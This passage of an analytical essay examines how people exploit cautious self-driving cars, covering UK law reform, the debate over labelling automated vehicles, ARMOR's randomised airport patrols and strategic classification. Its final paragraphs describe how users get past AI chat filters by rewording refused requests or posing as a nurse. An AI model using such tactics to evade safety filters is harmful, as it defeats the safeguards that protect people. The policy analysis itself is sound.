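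A new offence would also affect people who aren't exploiting the vehicles' caution. Sustrans opposed any "creep towards preventing people from crossing roads where they wish". A group of local authority public rights of way officers pointed out that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the carriageway. The group also said jaywalking laws could break up the network of footpaths. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation thought it somewhat exaggerated to fear that pedestrians would risk death because they "know" vehicles will stop. If the offence protected only automated vehicles, pedestrians would also need to be able to recognise one, which depends partly on whether the vehicles are labelled.

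FiveAI supported an offence of bullying or "gaming" automated vehicles, but warned that new offences could draw attention to ways of interfering with them. In answer to a separate question, 53 of 85 respondents saw a need for new offences of interference. That question also covered hacking, jamming and damage to sensors, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents supported punishing pedestrians.

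The United Kingdom has never had jaywalking laws, and when it ratified the Vienna Convention it declared that it did not consider itself bound by its jaywalking provisions. In 2018, the Commissions wrote that restricting pedestrians because of the shortcomings of automated vehicles did not appear justified "at this time", but they left open whether larger benefits from the technology might one day justify it.

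### From question 42 to the 2024 Act

The Commissions did not decide in 2019 whether a car may edge through people. They encouraged the government to consider a forum in which developers and regulators could work out how road rules should apply to automated vehicles. They also warned against expecting precise rules for every situation, since nobody could foresee every one.

By the third consultation, interference meant mainly damage and hacking. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), reports that 59 of 69 respondents agreed that the offence of tampering with a vehicle should cover all its physical parts and installed software. Sixty of 63 supported a more serious offence for interference that causes death or serious injury. None of the questions on interference concerned pedestrians who get in a car's way.

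The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022) published their final report on 26 January 2022. Its summary groups the recommendations on wrongful interference under tampering, taking vehicles without authority, and an aggravated offence of causing danger to road users. None of these is aimed at a pedestrian who delays a car by stepping into the road.

The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. According to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*, the transport secretary must judge this with particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles, and must also use the statement to assess the self-driving fleet's performance each year. Under the Act, the principles must be designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and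 competent human drivers", and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

The British standard is higher than the one the average driver meets. Clinch and Chamberlayne point out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that an average driver may be tired or distracted. Such lapses are part of the accidental deterrent in Millard-Ball's account, so a fleet that meets the British standard will probably deter fewer people.

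The standard does not rule out edging, because a careful and competent driver may also creep out of a car park through a crowd. It fits badly with programming a car to hit people, because no careful driver would continue towards someone he could stop for. A fleet that hit a few people on purpose but otherwise drove very safely could, in principle, still injure fewer people than careful human drivers do. Even so, a regulator who looked at the behaviour as well as the injury totals would have good reason to refuse authorisation.

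### The draft principles and the driverless pilots

The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) lists the draft's ten principles with short explanations. None mentions how assertive a car should be or what it may do when people obstruct it.

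Some of these principles still bear on question 42. A self-driving vehicle should behave predictably, which includes acting in ways that other road users understand and signalling its intentions clearly. Creeping forward slowly and visibly could satisfy this, but a car that chose at random whether to yield would struggle to. Vehicles should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. If a car relies on people getting out of its way, those who are slow to notice it or to move bear more of the risk, so a developer would have to show that the car stops for them. When risks do arise, the vehicle should seek to minimise the potential for harm, and carrying out a threat to hit pedestrians would conflict with that.

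Under the draft, vehicles should also be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. Clinch and Chamberlayne report that their law firm, Stewarts, found this wording weaker than the standard in the Act and asked for it to be strengthened. A developer could argue that approaching slowly and visibly is considerate, while Sustrans could argue that a vehicle must stop to be considerate.

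Industry would prefer to keep this room for interpretation. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the technology trade association techUK welcomes principles based on behaviour instead of numerical targets, and asks the government to apply them flexibly and in context. It also wants further guidance, which could specify how close a creeping car may come to a person. In October 2026, the Department for Transport was still analysing the responses. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the statement to go to Parliament for approval in 2027.

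Driverless pilots don't have to wait for it. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced that the government had laid regulations before Parliament in April 2026 for permits to carry passengers. Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles* (2026) dates the pilot programme's launch to May. The programme allows vehicles on public roads without a human driver, whereas earlier British trials needed a safety driver.

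Under the conditions listed in Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, and the operator must have effective ways to detect and respond to problems during a journey. A car trapped by a crowd would presumably count as such a problem, but the listed conditions don't specify whether it may edge out. In London, a passenger service also needs the consent of Transport for London. Its commissioner, Andy Lord, said around the time of the launch that no autonomous vehicle then operating in the UK met the city's requirements. The published accounts of the scheme describe how to get approval but don't report any driverless service already carrying passengers.

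## Volvo's unmarked cars and the dispute over labels

In 2016, ten years before the British driverless pilots, Volvo planned to lease 100 self-driving XC90s to customers in London from 2018. The cars would look like any other Volvo from the outside, so that people could not recognise them. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* quotes Erik Coelingh, a senior technical leader at the company, who was "pretty sure" that people would challenge marked cars by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way.

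### What became of the London trial

Customers would have driven the cars normally on most roads and switched to self-driving mode on certain ones, including the M4 between Heathrow airport and central London. Somebody would have been sitting in the driver's seat in either mode, so other drivers could not easily have told which mode a car was in. Volvo promised to take responsibility for any incident its software caused, even if the person at the wheel was reading a newspaper.

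Coelingh admitted he didn't know how people would react to a marked car. He thought it would be scientifically interesting to mark some of the cars and compare them with the rest, but he left them all unmarked "to be on the safe side". With no marked cars for comparison, the trial couldn't test the assumption behind his choice.

Volvo Cars had announced that the programme, Drive Me London, would start in early 2017 with a few semi-autonomous cars and expand to as many as 100 self-driving ones in 2018. A similar trial in Gothenburg was supposed to come first. ETSC's *Volvo dials down the hype on automated driving trial* (2018) reports that Volvo scaled back the Swedish trial in December 2017. Instead of 100 self-driving cars, it would involve 100 people over four years, who would begin with driver assistance already on sale. CAR magazine's *Volvo has delayed its driverless car program by four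 years* (2017) gives 2021 as the new target for the self-driving cars. No published account shows that the unmarked cars ever drove themselves in London, so nobody knows whether the disguise would have worked.

### What the London School of Economics found

News reports linked Volvo's decision to a London School of Economics study published the same month. For *Autonomous Vehicles*, Tennant, Howard and colleagues (2016) worked with the tyre company Goodyear to survey 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries and hold six focus groups with 48 people in total. Trusted Reviews' *Volvo's driverless cars will be unmarked to prevent them being bullied* wrongly gives the sample as 2,000 drivers. The study's peer-reviewed version, *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019), confirms that it was 11,827.

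Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* makes a more serious mistake about the survey. It says the survey showed that aggressive drivers will try to take advantage of automated cars, but in the researchers' summary, the talk of bullying comes from the focus groups. One British participant expected the cars to stop, and said "you're just going to nip round".

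The survey measured how open drivers were to automated cars and whether they drove more cooperatively or more combatively. A quarter of respondents said they at least sometimes forced their way into a merging queue. Of these, 64 percent were in the half of the sample that was more open to automated cars, which implies that about 45 percent of the other respondents were too.

This could mean that pushy drivers look forward to taking advantage of automated cars. Hsu (2016), in *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*, offers another explanation, that cooperative drivers trust the cars less because they miss the eye contact and other wordless signals they exchange with people. That would produce the same pattern even if nobody intended to bully the cars. Some focus group members even expected human drivers to become more courteous by following the cars' example. Coelingh's prediction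 may still have been right, but the survey doesn't show how many people would brake in front of a marked car.

### How long a disguise protects a cautious car

A pedestrian who can't recognise automated cars faces a risk of (1 − p)h, as worked out earlier for Millard-Ball's prediction. Here p is the automated cars' share of traffic and h is the chance that a human driver fails to stop. The table again sets h at one in 1,000.

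| Share of automated cars | Risk from any car, if none are marked | Risk from a marked automated car | Risk from a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 in 10,000 | 0 | 10 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 10 in 10,000 |

A man who would save 5 seconds by stepping out, and who counts a collision as a loss of 10,000 seconds, will step out only if the chance of a collision is below 5 in 10,000. If automated cars are unmarked, he waits for every car when a tenth of them are automated and steps out in front of every car when nine tenths are, changing his behaviour once the share passes half. The earlier figure, for someone who counts a collision as a loss of a million seconds, was 99.5 percent. As automated cars become more common, leaving them unmarked therefore stops deterring the people who fear a collision least before it stops deterring others.

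Volvo's 100 cars would have been a negligible share of London's traffic, so a driver who braked hard in front of one would have had to assume that the car behind had an ordinary driver, perhaps one looking at a phone. The disguise suited a small trial much better than it would suit a city full of automated cars.

The disguise also depends on human drivers remaining careless. If just one human driver in 10,000 failed to stop, the man in the example would step out in front of every car, even with only a tenth of them automated. Better emergency braking in ordinary cars would weaken the disguise even if the number of self-driving cars did not grow.

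Once most cars are automated, hiding which ones are automated also becomes dangerous for pedestrians. When 90 percent of cars are automated, the man steps out in front of human-driven cars too, and each of those exposes him to twice the risk he would accept. If he could recognise the human-driven cars, he would wait for them to pass.

Other drivers can still see how an unmarked self-driving car drives. If it leaves a long gap in front, any driver in the next lane can move into that gap, whether or not they know why it is there.

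### The case for labels

The computer scientist Toby Walsh had proposed the opposite of Volvo's plan a year earlier. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) called for a law requiring autonomous systems to be unlikely to be mistaken for anything else and to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name refers to the computing pioneer Alan Turing and to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh thinks that law was too restrictive, but agrees with its aim of warning the public until society has adjusted to a new technology. For cars, he suggests special plates, like those for learner drivers, or a flashing magenta light.

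He gives four examples of how a label would help. Other drivers could rely on an automated car to stop when the lights change. In fog, they could follow it more closely, because its radar can detect whether the road ahead is clear. At a four-way junction, they could assume it won't pull out aggressively when it doesn't have priority. At a diversion, they could expect it to slow down while it works out where to go.

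A bully could learn much of what he needs from the junction example, since a driver who is sure that the car won't be aggressive may go out of turn. Unexpected hard braking contributed to the collisions behind the Zoox recall, which makes the advice about fog look doubtful. People can learn from a label that software is driving, but not whether they should keep closer to the car or further away, and the answer may differ between makes.

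The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the British government, also favoured labels. Its report for the government, *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), argues that people have a right to know what sort of agents they share the road with. It starts from one of the British principles of robotics, which opposes designing robots to deceive vulnerable users and holds that "their machine nature should be transparent". An unmarked Volvo wouldn't have deceived anyone in order to exploit them, but its machine nature would not have been transparent.

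The Centre acknowledges two objections to labels. Companies may worry that people will take advantage of labelled cars' caution, or behave differently around them and distort the data the companies collect. Labels could also shift responsibility onto other drivers, who already make allowances for learners with L-plates. A developer might expect the same allowances for its software instead of improving it. On balance, the Centre recommends clear labels, with an additional signal on cars that either a person or software can drive, which would have included Volvo's London cars.

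The police have a more practical reason for wanting to know who is driving. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed that a user-in-charge should not be liable for breaches of driving rules while the software is driving, and that the police should refer such cases to a regulator. An officer who sees someone reading at the wheel therefore needs to know which mode the car is in. She could learn this from a radio signal that only police equipment can receive, without pedestrians learning it too. That separation isn't possible at the kerb, where the pedestrians who need the information and those who might exploit it rely on the same senses. A hidden signal would not satisfy the public's right to know, though.

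### What the public and the experts want

Tennant, Stares and colleagues surveyed 4,860 members of the British public at the end of 2021 for *Driverless Futures?* (2022). Eighty-six percent agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself, and 77 percent wanted self-driving vehicles to drive more cautiously than humans. Coelingh wanted to avoid cars that were both very cautious and easy to recognise, but large majorities favoured each of these traits.

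The researchers also questioned 80 experts, whom they found through their own contacts and specialist forums. Their report says that 46 percent of these experts agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself and that 61 percent rejected the idea, but the two figures can't both be right because they add up to more than 100 percent. HERE's *Debate worth having should automated vehicles hide in plain sight*, a company blog post, reports that nearly half agreed and almost a third disagreed, which fits the 46 percent figure. Either way, the experts were much less keen on labels than the public was.

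Jack Stilgoe, who led the project, says in Space Daily's *UK public want self driving cars to be labelled* that some developers fear labels will confuse people or lead them to take advantage of the vehicles. He also contributed to the Centre's report, which cites the 86 percent figure, so the report and the survey aren't independent support for labels.

### How people behave near a car they can identify

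Researchers have mostly compared cars that people believe to be automated with cars they believe a human is driving. Coelingh had a similar comparison in mind, except that his unmarked cars would also have been automated.

In an experiment reported in *In the driver's mind* (2024), participants decided whether to overtake while another car approached in the opposite lane. They knew beforehand whether that car was automated or human-driven, but the researchers didn't tell them how the automated one would behave. They overtook in the same way in both cases.

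The paper's review of earlier work suggests why. In two experiments at junctions without traffic lights, one of them by Trende and colleagues, drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of automated cars. Both teams had told participants something about how the automated cars behaved. Three other studies gave no such information and found no significant difference. These are only a few studies with different set-ups, but the pattern fits the game of chicken, where knowing that the other player is a machine helps a driver only if the driver also knows that it yields.

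Short experiments may still underestimate what a label does over several years, because it can have no effect when it first appears and a large one after people have learned what it stands for. Someone who has seen 50 marked cars stop can expect the next marked car to stop. If the cars are unmarked, she doesn't know which of the 50 were automated, so she learns much less about the software.

Not everyone notices that a car is driving itself. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), cyclists encountered a vehicle several times, sometimes with nobody in the driver's seat. A few noticed the empty seat and became curious, confused or more careful. Many saw nothing unusual, and for most of them, having a driver or not made no significant difference to how they interacted with the vehicle. These are the cyclists' own accounts, given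 after a controlled experiment in which they had nothing to gain by pushing in front of the vehicle.

Evidence from real traffic suggests the opposite. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses Waymo's recordings from cities including San Francisco and Phoenix to measure the gap drivers leave when they cut in front of another car. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo, about 2 metres less than in front of a human-driven car. Sixty-eight percent of drivers who cut in front of a Waymo left less than 10 metres, compared with 52 percent of those who cut in front of a human-driven car. Drivers also cut in front of Waymos at speeds 37 percent higher than in front of human-driven cars.

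This would be consistent with drivers recognising the cars and trusting them to brake. But according to the paper, the automated car also keeps a longer distance from the vehicle in front, which may create the space for such manoeuvres. The recordings don't show what the drivers were thinking or whether they had noticed that the car was a Waymo. If the longer following distance explains the result, painting over the logo and hiding the sensors would not change how drivers behave around the car.

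### Robotaxis and turquoise lamps

Robotaxi companies could hardly copy Volvo's plan, because their cars have an empty driver's seat, usually carry conspicuous sensors, and have to be identifiable to customers at the kerb. Waymo has instead changed how its cars drive, which works even if everyone recognises them. Walsh expected automated cars to become harder to identify as sensors shrank, which matters most for private cars with a person at the wheel.

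Such cars could carry a lamp that lights up only while the software is driving. Mercedes-Benz announced in December 2023 that it had permission to use turquoise lamps for this purpose, on test cars in California and on production cars in Nevada. Unlike a plate or a logo, a lamp can show a police officer or the driver behind that a person has taken over again.

A lamp is useful only if people can trust it. If a driver fitted a fake one so that he could look at his phone without attracting attention, pedestrians might step out in front of the car least likely to stop. Someone with a real self-driving car might disconnect the lamp to avoid being bullied. If lamps became compulsory, people could infer that a car without one had a human driver, so the rule would in effect label every car.

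Lamps would make the comparison that Coelingh passed up easy to run, if regulators allowed it. Each morning, the software could randomly enable or disable the lamp for the day, and the car would drive identically either way. A hundred cars, each driving itself for an hour a day, would cover 10,000 hours in 100 days, half of them with the lamp working. If other drivers forced an unlit car to brake once every 100 hours and a lit one twice as often, the researchers would count about 50 incidents without the lamp and 100 with it, a difference too large to put down to chance.

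## Publishing the rule and hiding the next move

Volvo planned to hide which cars were automated. An operator could instead let people recognise the cars but keep the rule they follow confidential, or publish the rule and hide only the next move. In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on the last idea. The program, ARMOR, randomly chose where to place checkpoints and, later, where to send dog patrols. The odds it used were meant to work even against an attacker who knew them.

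### One patrol for two terminals

Suppose an airport has two terminals but only one patrol. An unopposed attack does 4 units of damage at terminal A and 2 at terminal B. The patrol stops any attack at the terminal it is guarding, and the attacker can watch for weeks before choosing a target.

If the patrol is at A every day, the attacker goes to B and the airport loses 2. If it covers A with probability p, an attack on A costs 4(1 − p) on average. An attack on B costs 2p, because B is unguarded whenever the patrol is at A. The attacker chooses whichever is larger, so the airport does best when the two are equal:

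4(1 − p) = 2p, which gives p = 2/3 and an average loss of 4/3.

| Where the patrol is | Attacker's best choice | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always at A | B | 2 |
| At A and B on alternate days | A, on a day when the patrol is at B | 4 |
| At A half the time, at random | A | 2 |
| At A two thirds of the time, at random | Either | 4/3 |

Tossing a coin is no better than always guarding A, so the odds of guarding each terminal have to reflect its value. Alternating is the worst of the four options, because anyone who notices the pattern can wait for a day when their target is unguarded.

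With the patrol at A two thirds of the time, the airport can publish the odds without increasing its expected loss, as long as it keeps each day's draw secret. An attack causes an average loss of 4/3 at either terminal, so an attacker who knows the odds does no more damage than one who picks a terminal blindly. But if somebody tells him each morning where the patrol will be, he can wait for a day when it is at B and attack A, which triples the loss to 4.

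Publishing the odds may even prevent an attack. Suppose the attacker gains whatever the airport loses, but counts being caught as a loss of 5. If he attacks B, he has a 2/3 chance of gaining 2 and a 1/3 chance of losing 5, for an average loss of 1/3. If he attacks A, he loses 2 on average. He therefore does not attack if he knows the odds, but he does if he wrongly believes that nobody ever guards B.

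### How ARMOR chose the odds

The airport police had too few officers to watch every road and terminal. Before ARMOR, they ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and moved it through a fixed sequence of locations that eventually repeated (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010, *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*). Anyone who noted the locations for long enough could predict the next one.

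*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how the software replaced this sequence. The software treated the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the police commit to a mixed strategy and the attacker responds to it. The police didn't know who might attack, so the software included several types of attacker, such as smugglers and well-financed terrorists, with an estimate of how likely each type was.

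For each road or terminal, the program needed estimates of the chance of catching an attacker there, the damage an attack would do, and what the attacker would gain. Heavy traffic made attackers harder to catch, and an attacker might gain from the publicity even if caught. Each type of attacker could attack any one target or stay away. The program then found the odds that gave the police the best average result, given how each type would respond. The largest version, for dog patrols, compared 784 possible assignments of the dogs.

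In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B matter far more than C. The program might assign a 70 percent probability to guarding A and B, and 15 percent to each of the other two pairs. It then draws one pair for each time slot.

Officers could override the draw, for example if they had intelligence about a particular road. Frequent overrides would have brought back the patterns the software was meant to remove, so ARMOR displayed a warning when officers forbade a likely choice or forced an unlikely one. According to Taylor and colleagues, officers did not change the recommended schedules in practice.

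### What the evaluations found

In the model, three dog units scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six sent to terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, the three scored 1.37 and the six scored −1.47 (higher is better for the police). But these scores use the same estimates that ARMOR used to choose its odds, so with equal numbers of dogs it was bound to do at least as well. Pita, Jain and colleagues note in a later article, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009), that the schedules are optimal only if the estimates are accurate.

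Experiments with people tested a different assumption, that attackers respond sensibly to the odds. Taylor and colleagues describe a computer game in which players tried to steal gold guarded by pirates, for money that depended on how well they did. Some players knew exactly how the pirates divided their time and others knew nothing about it. ARMOR's method protected the gold better than equal odds in every version. This supports the claim that the odds can be public, though the players were not real attackers.

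The results at the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints and made five arrests. But a larger budget had allowed them to run several checkpoints at a time instead of one, which would have produced more finds under almost any schedule. Pita and colleagues had cautioned that arrests at the checkpoints were not a controlled experiment. Nobody can count the attacks ARMOR deterred, either.

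The police were open about the system, and local television, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Newsweek* all covered it. Taylor and colleagues write that "knowing about the system does not reduce its effectiveness".

Some details were meant to stay confidential, including the number of attacker types the program used at the airport. Pita and colleagues call this number secure information, but elsewhere in the same paper they say it was four. In their 2009 article, they call four the minimum. In the model, this slip does no harm because an attacker who already knows the odds gains nothing from knowing how the police arrived at them.

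ARMOR's approach doesn't carry over directly to a car that gives way to pedestrians. Travellers who aren't carrying weapons lose a few minutes at most by not knowing where the checkpoint is, but a pedestrian has to know whether the car in front of her will stop. Hiding the car's next move would endanger the people its caution is supposed to protect.

An operator could still randomise something that honest pedestrians don't need to know. Its cars could brake for everyone, while its staff reviewed one in 50 forced stops and reported clear cases of deliberate obstruction to the police. If the operator published the rate but not which stops it would pick, people would know that a car would stop for them, but not whether staff would review the recording. This would work only if the law covered such cases and the police could identify the person.

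### Scores that people try to raise

Many cautious systems don't choose at random. A bank that refuses loans to applicants it doubts usually compares a score with a fixed cut-off. It has no random draw to keep secret, so it can hide only the rule. Banks have reason to hide it, because applicants who know how the score works can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who hear about the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

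In their model, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other, who is being judged, may then change his details at a cost c. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so a change is worthwhile only if c is less than 2. The first player wants to judge people by their original details.

Suppose everyone with an honest score of at least 50 would repay a loan and nobody below 50 would. People can add up to 10 points by tricks such as opening extra credit cards, and adding more isn't worth the trouble. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 50, everyone with an honest score of 40 or more gets a loan. If it publishes a cut-off of 60, only people with honest scores of 50 or more can reach it. The bank then judges everyone correctly, but people between 50 and 60 have to use tricks to get a loan they deserved.

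Hardt and colleagues look for rules like the second one, which work even when everybody knows them. They tested their method on spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, and it did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the rule only a little. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information may leak and outsiders can often work out the rule from its results, but they accept that accurate decisions may sometimes require secrecy.

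### How hiding a cut-off can backfire

A bank might use the cut-off of 60 and also keep it secret for extra protection. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can make the bank's decisions worse.

Suppose applicants compare notes with friends and conclude that the cut-off is 59, when it is actually 60. Those with honest scores between 50 and 59 raise them to exactly 59, because they think any more effort would be wasted. Those between 59 and 60 think they have already passed and do nothing. The bank rejects all of them, although they would all have repaid. It gains nothing from their mistake, since nobody below 50 could have reached 60 anyway.

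People who game a score stop as soon as they think they have done enough, so guessing the cut-off one point too low affects everyone within ten points of it. Guessing one point too high does less damage. If applicants believe the cut-off is 61, those with scores of 51 or more still get in, and only those between 50 and 51 give up.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. They prove that hiding the rule raises the error rate if it changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the published rule's error rate. If the published rule gets 5 percent of people wrong and hiding it changes the outcome for 12 percent, at most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections of the published rule's mistakes. At least 7 are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 2 points.

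Secrecy can also help an institution whose rule is easy to game, as long as people keep guessing wrong. If the bank had set its cut-off at 50 without allowing for tricks, and applicants believed it was 49, everyone who relied on tricks would aim for 49 and fall short, and the bank would judge them correctly.

To see how large the effect might be, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend money to each other. They simulated how borrowers would alter six details they could change, such as the amount requested and the number of credit inquiries. When borrowers knew the rule, a classifier designed to resist gaming was about as accurate as an ordinary one was when nobody gamed it.

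When borrowers had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, the error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than when they knew the rule. Even with 4,096 results to learn from, it was still about 4 points higher. When borrowers had little information, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have accepted if they had known it.

The study simulated borrowers' behaviour and classed them as creditworthy if Prosper's own risk score was good, rather than if they had repaid a loan. The result also assumes that the lender sets its rule as if people knew it. A lender could allow for people's wrong guesses about the rule if it could predict them, but hiding the rule makes those guesses harder to predict.

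Secrecy also harmed some borrowers more than others. Prosper's records included a social network, and in one analysis each simulated borrower learned from the results of people near her in it. One well-connected woman correctly inferred that she would get a loan and left her application unchanged. Another would have been accepted without changes, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application. The lender rejected her because of those changes.

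### Publishing part of the rule

According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to show that an institution can make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule in full. Later work has found cases where an institution does better by publishing only part of its rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model in which an institution releases information gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass without unqualified people learning enough to game the rule.

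In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) let the institution publish a set of possible rules and privately choose one of them. In their example, a firm announces that its job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who want to be sure of passing have to prepare for both. This is easy for someone who is already good at both, but may take too much effort for someone who is good at only one.

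This resembles ARMOR, except that the firm doesn't publish any odds and candidates prepare for the worst case. With the right set of rules, the firm can judge people more accurately than it could if nobody adapted to the rule. But more ambiguity can also discourage qualified people from preparing, so Hikri and Rosenfeld look for the right amount, within limits that a regulator sets.

They find that hiding only the cut-off has a limited effect. The bank example suggests why. If the bank announces that its cut-off is between 60 and 65, cautious applicants who use tricks will aim for 65, just as they would if that were the published cut-off.

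Some rules are safe to publish because luck affects the result. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a case in which nobody gains by gaming a published cut-off, because people's measured scores vary randomly. Suppose exam marks vary around a candidate's true ability with a standard deviation of 10 points. One extra point then raises the chance of passing by at most 4 percentage points. If a pass is worth £1,000, the extra point is worth at most £40, so nobody would pay £50 for a trick that adds one point. Without the random variation, a candidate one point short would pay, because the extra point would guarantee a pass.

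The drawback is that luck decides many close cases. A candidate whose ability is one point above the pass mark fails about 46 percent of the time. An institution can also add randomness on purpose. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* notes that this may be necessary for the most accurate decisions but can cause legal problems.

### Whether to hide a cautious default

A car's fixed rule is hard to keep secret because people encounter it repeatedly. Suppose a robotaxi lets another car merge in front whenever that car is at least a certain distance ahead, and the operator doesn't reveal the distance. A driver who knows only that it is between 0 and 8 metres can try 4 metres first and then keep halving the remaining range. Five attempts narrow the range to 25 centimetres.

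A whole fleet usually runs the same software, so what one driver learns by testing a car is true of every car in the fleet, and a single video can show it to thousands of people.

Secrecy about the rule mostly hurts people who rarely encounter the cars, much as secrecy hurt Prosper borrowers who had few useful contacts. For example, a tourist who doesn't know the rule may wait for a car that would have stopped for her.

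Changing the rule often would make old knowledge less useful, but it has risks. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who don't know the current rule and respond to an average of earlier ones, and shows that withholding the current rule can make the institution's decisions worse. On a street, an unannounced change could also injure someone. If an update makes a car start moving sooner after a pedestrian passes, people used to the old version may still be in its way.

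The comparison with loans is limited because a bank wants to accept some people and refuse others, while a car should avoid hitting anyone, whatever their reason for being in the road. Hiding the car's rule can't help it sort people better if it treats them all the same.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that honest people don't need. A pedestrian has to know that a self-driving car brakes for people and roughly how much room it needs. She doesn't need to know how many times people can force it to stop before the operator reroutes it, but a group trying to keep cars off its street could use that number. The operator could reasonably keep the number confidential, though the group might work it out within a few weeks.

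### What the public should see and what a regulator should see

In their 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether developers of automated vehicles should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they assign to human lives. Of the 115 people and organisations who answered, 71 were in favour, 11 were against and 33 took neither position. The question was about how a car should choose between harms, so it covers only part of what a cautious default does.

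The main argument for publication was public trust. Trifords, a windscreen company, pointed to past cases in which a manufacturer had valued human life at less than the cost of fixing a fault. Charles Fox thought everyday contests over who goes first would matter more than rare life-and-death dilemmas. He said a carmaker whose brand was associated with "assertiveness and masculinity" had shown interest in programming its cars to match. Other road users would have good reason to want to know if a company did this.

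Some critics thought a published policy would reveal too little. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders expected the policies to be too abstract to be informative, and the Transport Planning Society thought they would mainly serve to reassure buyers. The National Physical Laboratory added that a policy has limited value unless tests show that the car's sensors and software can carry it out. FiveAI worried instead that the media would misinterpret what companies published. In the Commissions' account of the answers, nobody objects that people would use a published policy to exploit the cars.

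Many respondents, including some who favoured publication, wanted the government to set the policy. This would reduce the need for secrecy between companies, since they would all follow the same rule, but it would also make the rule easier for everyone to learn.

A company could also disclose confidential details only to a regulator. The Transport Safety Research Group saw the safety authority, and where necessary the courts, as the main readers of an ethics policy. Richard Morris of the government agency Innovate UK, answering in a personal capacity, wanted documents detailed enough for an accident investigator to work out what the car should have done. If the car followed its policy and the result was unacceptable, the company should change the policy. If the car didn't follow the policy, investigators should look for a fault.

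A regulator can check whether a secret threshold fits the published rule. Suppose a company says that its cars give pedestrians plenty of room, but the software accepts a gap of 20 centimetres. The public would see only that some cars pass closely. A regulator who knew the number could order the company to change it without revealing the exact limit to people who want to exploit the car.

This arrangement depends on the regulator having enough staff and expertise, and on the public trusting it. Cycling UK similarly said that safety data was useful only if the authority had the resources for detailed investigations. People affected by a bad threshold may not know enough to complain about it. The details may also become public if something goes wrong, as Tesla's seven conditions for rolling through a stop sign did in the recall report.

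Some secrets need to last only a short time. Once a checkpoint has closed, its location no longer helps an attacker, so the police could publish old schedules for others to check. Pita and colleagues did something similar. They published how often the police had used each of five checkpoints during one shift over two weeks, but replaced the locations with arbitrary numbers. The police used one checkpoint about 5 percent of the time in the first week and 24 percent in the second.

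Such a short record can't show whether the police followed the odds. The percentages suggest about 21 checkpoints a week, so the shares correspond to one use and five uses. If the intended odds for that checkpoint were one in seven, the police would use it three times in an average week, but could easily use it once or five times by chance. To check whether they followed the odds, a regulator would need to know the odds and have many weeks of records.

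Developers of AI chat models also have to decide how much to publish about their systems' caution. Some publish long documents about how their models should behave and what they should refuse, but they generally withhold the exact scores at which automated filters block a message or flag an account. The documents help both honest and dishonest users. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses may learn from them that it helps to explain why she needs to know, and someone pretending to be a nurse may learn the same thing.

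Withholding the thresholds gives limited protection, because a user whose request fails can reword it and try again within seconds. A developer can slow this down by limiting how often an account may retry after a refusal, and the limit works even if users know about it.
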